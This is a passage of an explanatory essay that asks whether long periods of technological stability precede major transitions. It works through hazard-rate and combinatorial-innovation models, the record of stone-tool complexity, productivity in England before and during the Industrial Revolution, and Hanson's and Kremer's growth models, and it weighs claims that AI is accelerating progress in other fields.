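# Do periods of technological stability precede major transitions? Historical cases and the claim that AI, quantum computing, synthetic biology and space are accelerating together

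## What counts as technological stability, transition and convergence

Output per head in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Growth varied from decade to decade, and the Great Depression interrupted it, but output has kept returning to the same trend. Other rich countries at the technological frontier have also grown fairly steadily. Some forecasters now expect growth to speed up. They argue that artificial intelligence (AI), whose abilities have changed greatly since 2023, is speeding up research in quantum computing, synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms for chosen purposes) and spaceflight, so that several technologies will accelerate together. They sometimes add that long quiet stretches came before earlier upheavals such as the Industrial Revolution, so the present steadiness may precede another.

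AI is improving much faster than the economy is growing. Growth of 2 percent a year doubles income in about 35 years. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a doubling time of seven months for the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that AI will accelerate growth, but he expects the process to be slowed by "weak links", or bottlenecks, which are steps that nobody can speed up and that limit how much faster the whole process can go. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI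 modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19 percent. Spread over twenty years, that increase would add a little under one percentage point to annual growth, and then the extra growth would stop.

### Measures and scales

Technological stability and transition are relative to a chosen measure, such as the price of a product, the speed of a vehicle or output per head. A stable period is one in which the measure stays flat or grows at a constant rate. A transition is a lasting change in its level or growth rate that is large compared with how much it varied before.

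Microchips show why. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, so by this definition a fast-changing industry was in a stable period the whole time. Jones (2023) points out in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that by the end each doubling took 18 times as many researchers, which means that progress per researcher fell sharply during the same period. The seven-month doubling in AI is also a stable period for as long as it lasts, and a transition in that measure would be a change in the doubling time.

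The 2 percent line also looks less stable when broken into its components. Productivity growth, one of them, has slowed since 2003. In Jones's breakdown of US growth since the 1950s, only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points come from population growth, which in his theory is the one source that can last. The rest came from rising education (0.5), a growing share of effort going into research (0.7), better use of people's talents (0.3) and a larger share of the population in work (0.2), none of which can keep rising indefinitely. The total may therefore have stayed steady partly by luck, as one temporary source replaced another, and a break downward is as possible as a break upward.

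Whether growth looks stable also depends on how far back the data go. Output per head at the frontier has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observes that total world output has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. The comparison is imperfect because total output also reflects population growth.

The scale of the thing measured also matters. Single devices tend to follow an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then slowly again as they near their limits. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A technology at 10 percent of its ceiling therefore still grows at 90 percent of its original rate, and is hard to distinguish from one with no ceiling using the data alone.

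In a long-running dispute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual devices follow S-curves but argues that each technology builds on the last, so the successive curves add up to one exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis replies that the sum is probably an S-curve too, and that Kurzweil has mistaken its middle for endless growth. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the curve-fitting on both sides unconvincing. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, though he offered the figure as a notional one. In the United States, adoption is now about 92 percent and still rising. Fisher and Severini think the choice between stagnation, steady growth and runaway growth depends on an assumption about whether new ideas will outpace new bottlenecks, which past data cannot settle.

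*Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) describes a cycle within industries that is familiar in the study of innovation. A breakthrough ends a stable period, the industry settles on a "dominant design" that incorporates the breakthrough, and small improvements to that design fill the next stable period. An industry can repeat this cycle several times without any unusual change in national output.

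This holds even for general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions, as electricity did. Jones lists the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and semiconductors, and finds that none of them raised US growth above its trend in the past 150 years. He suggests that a new one every few decades may have kept growth from falling below 2 percent. If so, the economy's steady growth has depended on repeated transitions within industries, and AI might be another.

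### Four claims that sound alike

The idea that stability comes before a transition can mean at least four things, and arguments about AI and growth often slide from one to another:

- Every transition follows something slower.
- A long stable period makes a transition more likely.
- Stagnation causes transitions.
- A stable period is no evidence against a transition.

Every upward transition follows a slower period by definition, because a jump in the growth rate has to start from a lower rate. Examples of this pattern, however many, are therefore not evidence about the next decade.

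The claim that a long stable period makes a transition more likely can be tested by comparing stable periods of different lengths. A period that has lasted eighty years should be more likely to end in the next decade than one that has lasted twenty. If long and short periods are equally likely to end, the claim is false. It could be true if useful knowledge accumulates during stable periods, or if a technology needs several preparatory steps before any change appears in the chosen measure.

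The claim that stagnation causes transitions adds a mechanism, perhaps that firms become willing to gamble on new products when their old ones no longer earn much. Evidence that transitions become more likely with time would not establish this mechanism, because knowledge can accumulate during steady growth just as well as during a slump. Stagnation is also narrower than stability, because steady growth counts as stable but not stagnant, as when chip density grew at 35 percent a year.

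The claim that a stable period is no evidence against a transition is usually a reply to sceptics who point to 150 years of 2 percent growth and ask why the next ten years should be different. Whether the reply is sound depends on how the chance of a transition changes over time.

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a transition begins, given that it has not begun yet. The idea comes from insurance and engineering. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares it to a speedometer reading because it gives the rate at which the surviving units are failing at one instant. For technology, the unit is a stable period and the failure is the transition that ends it, after which time is counted again from zero.

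Suppose that transitions come every 50 years on average. In the simplest case the hazard is constant, at 1/50 or 2 percent a year. The chance of a transition within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/50), or 18 percent for a decade. That chance is the same just after a transition as after a century without one, so a transition is never overdue. NIST's *Exponential* notes that the exponential is the only distribution of waiting times with a constant hazard.

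Now keep the 50-year average but let the hazard start at zero and rise in a straight line, as it might for a machine part that wears out. This is a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 2. The chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−(t/s)²), and an average wait of 50 years requires s to be about 56.4. A transition in the first decade has a chance of only 3 percent. After 50 quiet years, the chance for the next decade is 29 percent. (Divide the chance of lasting 60 years by the chance of lasting 50, and subtract the result from 1.)

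Both calculations assume a known rate, but for technology the rate is rarely known. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. If a forecaster's estimate for the first year is 1/N, then after n years without success it becomes 1/(N + n/v), where a larger v makes the estimate fall more slowly. With N = 50 and v = 1, fifty years without success cut the estimate from 1/50 a year to 1/100. The true chance is the same throughout, but the forecaster has learned that it is probably lower than the first estimate.

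| Quiet years so far | Constant hazard | Hazard rising from zero | Unknown rate, first guess 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3% | 17% |
| 50 | 18% | 29% | 9% |
| 100 | 18% | 48% | 6% |

*Chance of a transition in the next ten years.*

Some people go further and hold that the hazard falls as a technology ages. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from other civilisations might last, sets out the mathematics of "Lindy's law", under which a technology's expected future life grows in proportion to its present age. If expected future life equals present age, a 50-year-old technology can expect to last another 50 years, and its chance of ending within the next decade is 31 percent. At 100 years old, that chance is 17 percent.

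A sceptic of rapid change and a believer in it can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same quiet half-century without either making an arithmetical error. That half-century is not enough evidence to show which of them is right. Fifty quiet years have a probability of 37 percent under the constant hazard, 46 percent under the rising one and 49 percent under the unknown rate, and these figures are far too close to tell the models apart. Telling them apart takes many quiet stretches, including some that ended and some that did not, or direct evidence about what was building up during them.

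Stability is no evidence against a transition if the hazard is constant and known. Usually the hazard is uncertain, and stability is then evidence against a transition, though it may be weak. Davidson studies artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. If the estimated yearly chance of achieving it was 1/300 in 1956, when the field began, the 64 years without success to 2020 lower the estimate only to 1/364. The change is small because the initial estimate already implied a long wait. Davidson also tried models in which developers must complete several steps in sequence. In these models, the yearly chance starts very low, climbs to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, it is within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

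### Convergence

The OECD's *Technology convergence* (2025), a chapter in its science and technology outlook, distinguishes two kinds of convergence. In co-evolution, technologies stay distinct but advance each other, as when better computing hardware makes AI more powerful. In fusion, knowledge and tools from different fields fully integrate to form a new field. People also use "convergence" for products that combine several technologies, such as brain-computer interfaces, but these can appear even if technological progress has not sped up.

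The forecasters' argument depends on something close to co-evolution, in which the fields speed each other up and the gains can compound. If AI makes biologists twice as fast but biology does nothing for AI, biology gets a single boost.

Suppose four unconnected fields each have the constant 2 percent hazard. The chance that at least one has a transition in the next decade is 55 percent, and the chance that all four do is about 0.1 percent. A transition in one field is therefore poor evidence of convergence, because it would often happen by chance. Transitions in all four within the same decade would be strong evidence of a link, which could be help from one field to another or a shared cause such as cheap computing or a surge in investment.

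### Which cases to look at

Studying only famous transitions biases the answer. Suppose that ten out of a hundred quiet fifty-year periods were followed by a transition within a decade. A historian who studies only those ten will find a long quiet period before every transition, and may conclude that long quiet periods lead to transitions. Only one in ten of the quiet periods was followed by a transition, but historians seldom write books about the other ninety.

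The same problem affects evidence about sudden jumps. Grace and colleagues searched the history of technology for extremely rapid progress and found several events that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) stresses that the search was extensive, and Grace judged the underlying frequency of such events to be fairly low. A commenter in the online discussion *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* listed the best examples of quick and dramatic progress, yet these milestones took more than 50 years on average. The list left out the many projects that failed.

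We also can't estimate from ten cases how often stability precedes a transition, but including cases with different outcomes gives some protection against selection bias. Stone tools and Britain before its industrial take-off are the standard examples of long stability followed by upheaval. Lists of major innovations help test whether stagnation causes transitions, and the records of the cement, glass and minicomputer industries cover uneventful years as well as breakthroughs. Factory electrification is a transition whose economic effects came late. Forecasts of convergence from the early 2000s are on record and old enough to check. AI, quantum computing, synthetic biology and space travel are included because the current argument names them, with space travel and aviation treated as one case. Airliners still fly at about the speed they reached in the 1960s, so that period of stability has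 not ended.

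## Stone tools and the mathematics of combining inventions

The longest stable period in the record of human technology was the era of early stone tools. From 3.3 million to 1.8 million years ago, hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) made tools in two to four steps. Over the next 1.2 million years, this rose to only four to seven steps. After about 600,000 years ago, it rose to as many as 18.

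These counts come from *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024). Archaeologists can reconstruct how a toolmaker worked from the scars on a stone and the waste flakes around it. Paige and Perreault used published reconstructions to record which of 33 possible "procedural units" each toolmaking sequence contained. These units include heating the stone so that it flakes better, turning the core and grinding an edge. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) lists them all. The more units a sequence contains, the more complex the tool.

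To estimate what one individual could work out alone, Paige and Perreault also counted the steps in tools made by nonhuman primates, by people with no experience of shaping stone, and by random flaking. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives the usual range for these as one to six steps. Hominin tools were within or barely above that range until 600,000 years ago, but many later ones took more than ten steps. Paige and Perreault infer that hominins had come to rely on cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps the improvements of the last and adds its own. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) notes that consistent evidence of hearths and controlled fire comes from the same period.

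It is harder to establish how sudden the change was. The range of 5 to 18 steps pools 600,000 years, and one of the most elaborate examples, a blade from Finland, is only about 10,000 years old. Most of the assemblages in the data set date from the last few thousand years, and a larger sample will include more extremes. Sampling does not explain the whole rise, because Neanderthals were already making tools in 9 to 13 steps. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, compared 1,197 assemblages and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. He placed the speed-up somewhere in the last million years and warned that errors in dating sites could shift it. Ropes, nets and most wooden objects have rotted away, so earlier advances in those materials would be invisible.

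The stable period also looks less stable by other measures. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* examines how deeply toolmakers nested some actions inside others. The Acheulean industry, known for its hand axes, shows deeper nesting than the older Oldowan, although both fall in the period of low step counts.

The hazard rate depends on whether hominins were slowly accumulating know-how during this time. If they were, the stable period became more likely to end the longer it lasted. If each generation reinvented the same few tools, the period's length had no bearing on when it would end, and the transition came because the toolmakers themselves had changed, perhaps by acquiring language. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* supports reinvention, arguing that an individual could in principle have discovered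 how to make the early tools without copying anyone. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the African Oldowan record long enough to suggest that toolmaking knowledge was ever lost. Accumulation would predict this, but hominins who could reinvent a tool at any time would leave no gaps either.

### The adjacent possible

If know-how was accumulating, a simple model can explain why so little happened for so long. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. A stone-tipped spear enters the adjacent possible once people have shafts, points and something to bind them with. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places such composite tools among the earliest evidence of cumulative culture, between 750,000 and 125,000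 years ago.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned the idea into an equation and used it to explain the Industrial Revolution. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study the following version, in which the sum runs from i = 2 to M(t):

M(t+1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ α_i C(M(t), i)

- M(t) is the number of distinct items, such as types of tool, at step t. A step has no fixed length in years.
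- μ is the extinction rate, the fraction of items that drop out of use at each step.
- C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i items from the M(t) that exist. Five items give ten pairs, ten triples, five foursomes and one set of all five.
- α_i is the fraction of combinations of i items that yield something new at each step. It normally falls as i rises, because it is harder to make many parts work together.

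The arithmetic is easiest when α is the same for combinations of every size. There are 2^M − M − 1 possible combinations of two or more items from a set of M, so the expected gain per step is α times that number. The table uses α = 0.01 and assumes no extinction.

| Items | Possible combinations | Steps to add the next item |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 52 |
| 3 | 4 | about 16 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 or 7 |
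| 5 | 26 | about 3 |
| 10 | 1,013 | less than 1 |

Each new item at least doubles the number of combinations, because every old combination remains available and can also include the new item. With items A and B, the only combination is AB. Adding C gives AC, BC and ABC. Each wait for a new item is therefore at most half as long as the one before. If the first wait takes T steps, all the later ones together take no more than another T, since T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + ... never exceeds T. If items can arrive at any moment, their number becomes infinite in a finite time.

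When items arrive only at whole steps, the number stays finite but grows very quickly. A collection of ten items gains about ten more in the first step and over 11,000 in the second, and after the third the total has more than 3,000 digits. Cortês and colleagues define the explosion as the point where the total passes 10 billion. They calculate that this takes 4 steps starting from 10 items (apparently counting the starting point as a step) and 85 starting from 2. Most of those 85 steps pass before the first new item is complete.

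The repeated halving depends on a combination of fifty parts being as likely to work as a pair. Suppose instead that each extra part divides the chance of success by a large number, a. While the collection size, M, is much smaller than a, adding one item multiplies the growth rate by only (M + 1)/(M − 1), an increase of about 2 percent when M is 100. Growth still explodes eventually, but the wait is roughly proportional to a. Starting from 10 items with α_2 at 1/a, the explosion takes 25 steps when a is 100 and 216 when a is 1,000.

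Below a critical rate, extinction only delays the explosion. In the example that starts with 2 items, the critical rate is 0.5 percent per step. A rate of 0.1 percent delays the explosion from step 85 to step 94, and 0.499 percent delays it to step 504. At 1 percent the collection dwindles to nothing. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) added chance to the model and proved that every such collection eventually either explodes or dies out. A long flat stretch can precede either outcome.

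With chance included, the model also has a hazard rate. In one of Steel and colleagues' examples, 10 items with no extinction take an average of 242 units of time to explode, with a standard deviation of only 12. The chance of an explosion is close to nil for the first 200 units and then rises very steeply. If technology works like this, a long stable period makes a transition more likely. But the hazard depends on how many items exist, so time raises it only if items are accumulating. The model can therefore help with the stone-tool record only if hominins were adding to their stock of tools during the quiet era. Steel and colleagues suggest that they were, from perhaps a dozen types of tool 2.6 million years ago to several hundred by 50,000 to 15,000 years ago, but these are loose estimates.

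### Steady growth before an explosion

A flat line poorly describes a modern economy, so Cortês and colleagues also study a "two-scale" version, in which people can improve a single item without combining it with anything, as when a designer fixes a fault in last year's model. This adds a term α_1 M(t) to the equation. In their example, improvement adds 1 percent per step, and α for combinations is one in a million.

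At first the combinations hardly matter, and the collection grows at a steady 1 percent per step. But the number of combinations doubles with every new item, while the number of improvements rises only in proportion to the collection. The two contributions become comparable at about 17 items. A collection that starts with 2 items reaches that size near step 210, and then growth explodes. Cortês and colleagues say that the curve gives "essentially no warning", and the arithmetic supports this. At step 190 the growth rate has risen from 1 percent to only about 1.07 percent, a change too small to detect in real economic data.

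The 2 percent growth of the United States could therefore continue indefinitely or be the first phase of such a curve, and the growth figures alone would look the same in either case. This weakens the sceptic's argument from 150 years of steady growth, but it does not show that an explosion is coming, since a model with no combinations produces the same steady growth.

Data on where new items come from would be more useful. In the two-scale example, combinations account for about 1 percent of new items at step 160, about 7 percent at step 190 and nearly half by the time the collection holds 17 items. If the model describes the economy, the share of new products that combine existing ones should rise well before total growth does.

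### Objections to the model

Koppl and colleagues fitted their version of the model to total world output from AD 1 to 2015. They argue that the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause, because tinkering would produce a takeoff "with probability one". This certainty depends on assuming that the number of goods never falls. If goods can disappear, Steel and colleagues' proof allows for the whole collection to die out instead.

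The fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, the economist Arthur Diamond (2026) objects that the model is curve-fitting, and points out that Koppl and colleagues set the chance that a plausible combination succeeds at 0.0006 without independent evidence for the figure. They also used actual population figures in the calculation. World population stayed nearly flat for a long time and then rose steeply, so some of the match with output comes from the population data and would be there whatever the theory of invention.

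Diamond also objects that the fitted model allows no combination of more than four goods, though even a pencil has five main components. This matters less, because people can assemble a pencil in stages, each combining four goods or fewer. His broader objection is that fixed probabilities leave no room for inventors, entrepreneurs or the laws that help or hinder them. Koppl and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that bad institutions merely lower the probability of success and that even a very low probability eventually leads to takeoff. But the wait is inversely proportional to that probability, so institutions that halved the probability would double the wait. The model therefore cannot explain the timing of the takeoff without the causes it sets aside.

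Forecasters also cannot use a fitted curve of this kind to date the next explosion. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, point out that growth becomes infinite only in the continuous version of the equation, and that the models contain no outside limits such as finite resources. The estimated date also depends on when the data end. They write that Charlemagne would have projected a world population explosion 300 years ahead, and Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, one 30 years ahead. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and, half in jest, projected an explosion on Friday, 13 November 2026, but the population growth rate has been falling since about 1970.

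A more basic problem is that somebody has to try the combinations. A hundred items yield about 10^30 of them. If all 8 billion people tested one a day, they would need about 400 million billion years to test them all. Yet the equation assumes that a fixed fraction succeeds at every step, however long the list becomes, and it leaves out the effort spent on failures. Cortês and colleagues acknowledge that the number of inventors should limit the process and leave a version with that limit for future work.

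The economist Martin Weitzman had already built a model with such a limit in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his model, researchers combine ideas in pairs, and turning a promising pair into something usable takes resources. Possible pairs soon outnumber those that anyone has the resources to develop. The capacity to develop ideas then limits growth, which can settle at a steady rate that depends on the share of income a society spends on developing them. Under this model, the 2 percent line could instead mean that the number of possible combinations exploded long ago and the economy has been working through the backlog ever since. AI could then raise growth by making development cheaper, though bottlenecks would limit the gain.

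Patents provide some evidence that combination need not lead to an explosion. The US patent office labels each invention with codes for the technologies it uses, so a patent is a combination of codes. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of distinct codes grew linearly until 1980, while the number of patents grew exponentially. The mathematics predicts this when ingredients arrive at a constant pace, since each new code multiplies the possible combinations by about the same factor. Growth explodes only if new inventions quickly become ingredients, but in the patent record new ingredients appeared much more slowly than new inventions.

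## Britain before and during the Industrial Revolution

Archaeologists can't yet tell whether early toolmakers slowly accumulated know-how during their long stable period. Usable evidence on English wages and population begins in the thirteenth century, and economists have searched it for similar hidden progress before the Industrial Revolution.

### The Malthusian mechanism

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population growth tends to cancel any rise in living standards. Later economists used his argument to explain how technology could advance for centuries without making people richer:

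1. Farmers adopt a better technique, such as a new crop rotation, and wages rise.
2. Better-fed people marry earlier and lose fewer children, so the population grows.
3. The amount of land stays the same, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the last one did, and wages fall.
4. The population stops growing once wages are back at the level where births only just replace deaths.

Wages end at their starting level, but the population is larger and farms better. The period is therefore stable in output per head but not in population.

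Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, express the third step as an equation for the real wage, W:

W = (1 − α) A (Z/L)^α

In this model, wages rise with productivity and fall as more workers share a fixed amount of land. The parameter α measures how strongly this crowding lowers wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the Black Death by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s. At their estimate of 0.70, halving the population raises wages by 62 percent. A 10 percent rise in productivity raises wages by 10 percent at first, but the gain disappears once the population has grown 15 percent.

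Population growth brought high wages back down very slowly. A doubling of incomes in England added only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade to population growth, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. Wages could therefore stay high for several generations, in what historians sometimes call a golden age, even though population growth would eventually lower them.

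### Galor's unified growth theory

The economist Oded Galor explains the eventual escape with the same mechanism. More people produce more inventions, and better technology supports more people, so growth in each speeds up the other. For a long time, population growth cancels the gains in output per head. Eventually technology changes so fast that schooling becomes more valuable, because educated workers cope better with unfamiliar methods. Parents then have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Population growth no longer cancels the gains, and output per head starts to rise.

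In *The Journey of Humanity* (2022), Galor compares this to heating water in a kettle. The temperature rises steadily, but the surface stays calm until the water boils. In this analogy, the hazard rate of a transition rises as the stable period goes on. Anyone who could measure the "temperature" and knew the boiling point would have some warning, but economists have inferred the boiling point only from when growth took off.

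### When productivity began to grow

Bouscasse and colleagues looked for rising productivity in decade averages from 1250 to the 1860s. They used the wages of unskilled building workers, demographers' population estimates from 1540 onwards, and population trends in manor and village records for earlier years. They then used the equation to calculate productivity from wages, population and α.

Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. Wages then fell as the population recovered between 1450 and 1600. By the 1630s both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. After that, the country could support more people at any given wage.

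The most likely date for the start of growth is 1600, but it is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, growth has a 60 percent chance of having begun before 1640 and a 73 percent chance of having begun before 1680. The growth rates also depend on the model:

| Model | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital and population feedback added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
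| Land also allowed to matter less after 1760 (preferred) | 0% | 2% | 5% |

*Productivity growth per decade in England, from Bouscasse and colleagues.*

Before 1600, English productivity was about as flat as living standards. In a Malthusian economy, population growth can keep living standards flat even as technology improves, but England seems to have had little technological progress in this period. This fits poorly with Galor's theory but doesn't refute it. The estimate of productivity growth for those years could be off by about 1 percentage point a decade either way. World population figures imply growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, which would have raised productivity by 15 percent between 1250 and 1590 without showing up clearly in the English data. The relevant population may also be Europe's or the world's rather than England's, since printing and many other inventions reached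 England from abroad.

Other historians' estimates differ more. In Gregory Clark's series, English productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it almost doubled between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the disagreement to an error in the 2010 version of Clark's series, which created a false drop of about a fifth in the 1540s. Their method assumes that employers paid workers what their labour added to output. If wages moved closer to that level over time, the method would wrongly count the change as productivity growth.

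### A sudden end or a slow one

The traditional date for the end of Britain's stable period is the late eighteenth century, about 200 years after the date that Bouscasse and colleagues favour. Until the 1980s the standard figures showed British growth rising sharply at that point. Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley then separately revised them. In *British Industrialization Before 1841*, first published in 1982, Harley found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than people thought, so industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice as high as they had assumed. Crafts's estimates of growth in national product per head, reported in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, are 0.31 percent a year for 1700–60 and 0.35 percent for 1780–1801, so growth per head had barely risen by 1801.

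Later work has changed the details more than the conclusion. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts raised his estimate of productivity growth in industry, though not to the level earlier writers had claimed. His 2021 review of the research, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, still finds a gradual acceleration and no "take-off".

Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimate that output per head grew by 0.03 percent a year before 1663, 0.84 percent from 1663 to 1707, 0.27 percent from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03 percent after that. They chose these dates by eye, starting from an existing historical account, so the changes between periods are less precise than they look. In these estimates, growth slowed for more than a century before rising to its highest rate.

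Population explains much of this pattern. Productivity probably began to grow around 1600, but the population was growing too and absorbed the gains. Between 1650 and 1750 the population stopped growing, and output per head rose. The population then surged, and wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 although productivity was rising, so living standards did not rise during part of the Industrial Revolution. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for keeping the gains of this period, but Bouscasse and colleagues think Malthusian population pressure is enough to explain the stagnant wages.

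The economy was also changing long before the famous machines arrived. Harley (2019), in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium*, reports that about two-thirds of working men in England farmed in 1600, but only about 40 percent did by the mid-eighteenth century. Over those 150 years, the population grew by 40 percent while the number of male farm workers fell by a tenth. If trade in food and the work of women and children made little difference, each male farm worker was feeding about 55 percent more people by the end of the period.

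Individual industries did change suddenly. The relative price of a standard piece of cotton cloth fell by about four-fifths between the early 1780s and the late 1820s. National income rose much less, partly because Britain exported so much cloth that lower prices gave foreign customers a large share of the benefit.

Whether productivity growth jumped after 1810 depends on how the model treats land. Before steam power, energy came mostly from firewood and from animals that needed pasture, so the supply of land severely limited output. Coal removed much of that limit. In the preferred model of Bouscasse and colleagues, a 1 percent increase in land would raise output by 0.54 percent before 1760 but by only 0.29 percent by 1860. If this effect is held fixed instead, the reduced dependence on land is counted as productivity growth, and a sharper jump is needed to explain how wages could rise while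 the population was growing so fast.

For the economy as a whole, then, the period of stability ended over about two centuries. Growth was slow just before the classic Industrial Revolution, but living standards were already well above their medieval level. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015), in *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline*, use annual figures for six European countries and also reject the idea that living standards had shown no long-run growth by then, though they agree that sustained growth is recent.

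### Mokyr on useful knowledge

If productivity stood still for 350 years and then began to grow, something may have changed besides the number of people and techniques. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks people changed how they produced and shared knowledge. He received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the conditions for sustained technological progress. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of growth through "creative destruction", in which new products displace old ones.

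Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Medieval craftsmen had many techniques but seldom understood why they worked, so they could not predict which changes would help, and improvement tended to stall. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, scholars and craftsmen began to exchange what they knew. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, for instance, used atmospheric pressure, which natural philosophers had demonstrated in the previous century. Working engines then raised new questions for scientists. Mokyr adds that Britain had unusually skilled mechanics to build the new machines and a Parliament willing to overrule groups that opposed the machines. Europe's political divisions also helped, because thinkers who offended one ruler could move to another country.

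This account more easily explains why China, which had many more people than Britain and a long lead in several technologies, did not industrialise first. Galor answers that geography, institutions and culture also affect how fast technology and population build up, which brings his theory closer to this account. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, combines the two in one model. More people produce more ideas, as in Galor's theory, but the most important factor in Jones's simulated transition is the rise in inventors' share of output.

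The timing of growth in England rules out some institutional explanations. Growth probably began before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and made property more secure, and it did not speed up much afterwards. Printing, rising literacy and overseas trade fit the timing better. So does a new belief in progress through science, but Bouscasse and colleagues point out that such cultural theories don't imply a precise date. Mokyr's work often treats manufacturing as the source of progress and farming as stagnant. Harley thinks this seriously distorts the British case, where farming improved greatly before 1750.

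If Mokyr is right, the length of a stable period is little help in predicting when it will end. Five more centuries of medieval craft might have produced more techniques without leading to an industrial revolution.

### Hanson's growth modes

Some forecasters treat the Industrial Revolution as one of a series of transitions and try to predict the next from the earlier ones. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson divides history into periods in which world output doubled at a steady pace, and adds the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

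| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 144 to 246 times |

Hanson gets the last row by dividing 6.3 years by each of the earlier speed-ups. To date the next transition, he assumes the industrial mode will last as many doublings as an earlier one did. This gives dates from 1976 to 2120, depending on which earlier mode he uses and how he counts.

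Three ratios are very little evidence, and the estimates depend heavily on the choice of model. The figures above come from Hanson's preferred model, which lets an old and a new growth mode help or replace each other. A simpler version adds the modes together and gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to 4 years. When Hanson tested both on data up to 1900, the simpler version predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

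His preferred model has also done badly since. World output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, much slower than the model's 6.3 years. He explained the gap by arguing that the industrial transition was still under way and would reach its midpoint in 2020. If so, growth should have sped up, but output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

Hanson more usefully suggests looking for the next growth mode while it is still small. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double, so the pace of the industrial economy was visible in science long before it appeared in total output. Hanson warns that most fast-growing activities slow down before they lift the whole economy, and nobody in 1750 could have known that science would be an exception.

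### Growth that speeds up with size

Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on population and technology describes one continuous acceleration rather than Hanson's separate modes. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then advances at a rate proportional to population. Population keeps pace with technology under the Malthusian mechanism, so the population growth rate is also proportional to population.

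A more general form, for population or output, is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where Y is the size of the economy and a is a positive constant. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, g = aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. If b is positive, a larger economy grows faster. Kremer's case is b = 1.

To see where this leads, put everything involving Y on one side and integrate from the present size, Y₀:

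Y₀^(−b) − Y^(−b) = abt

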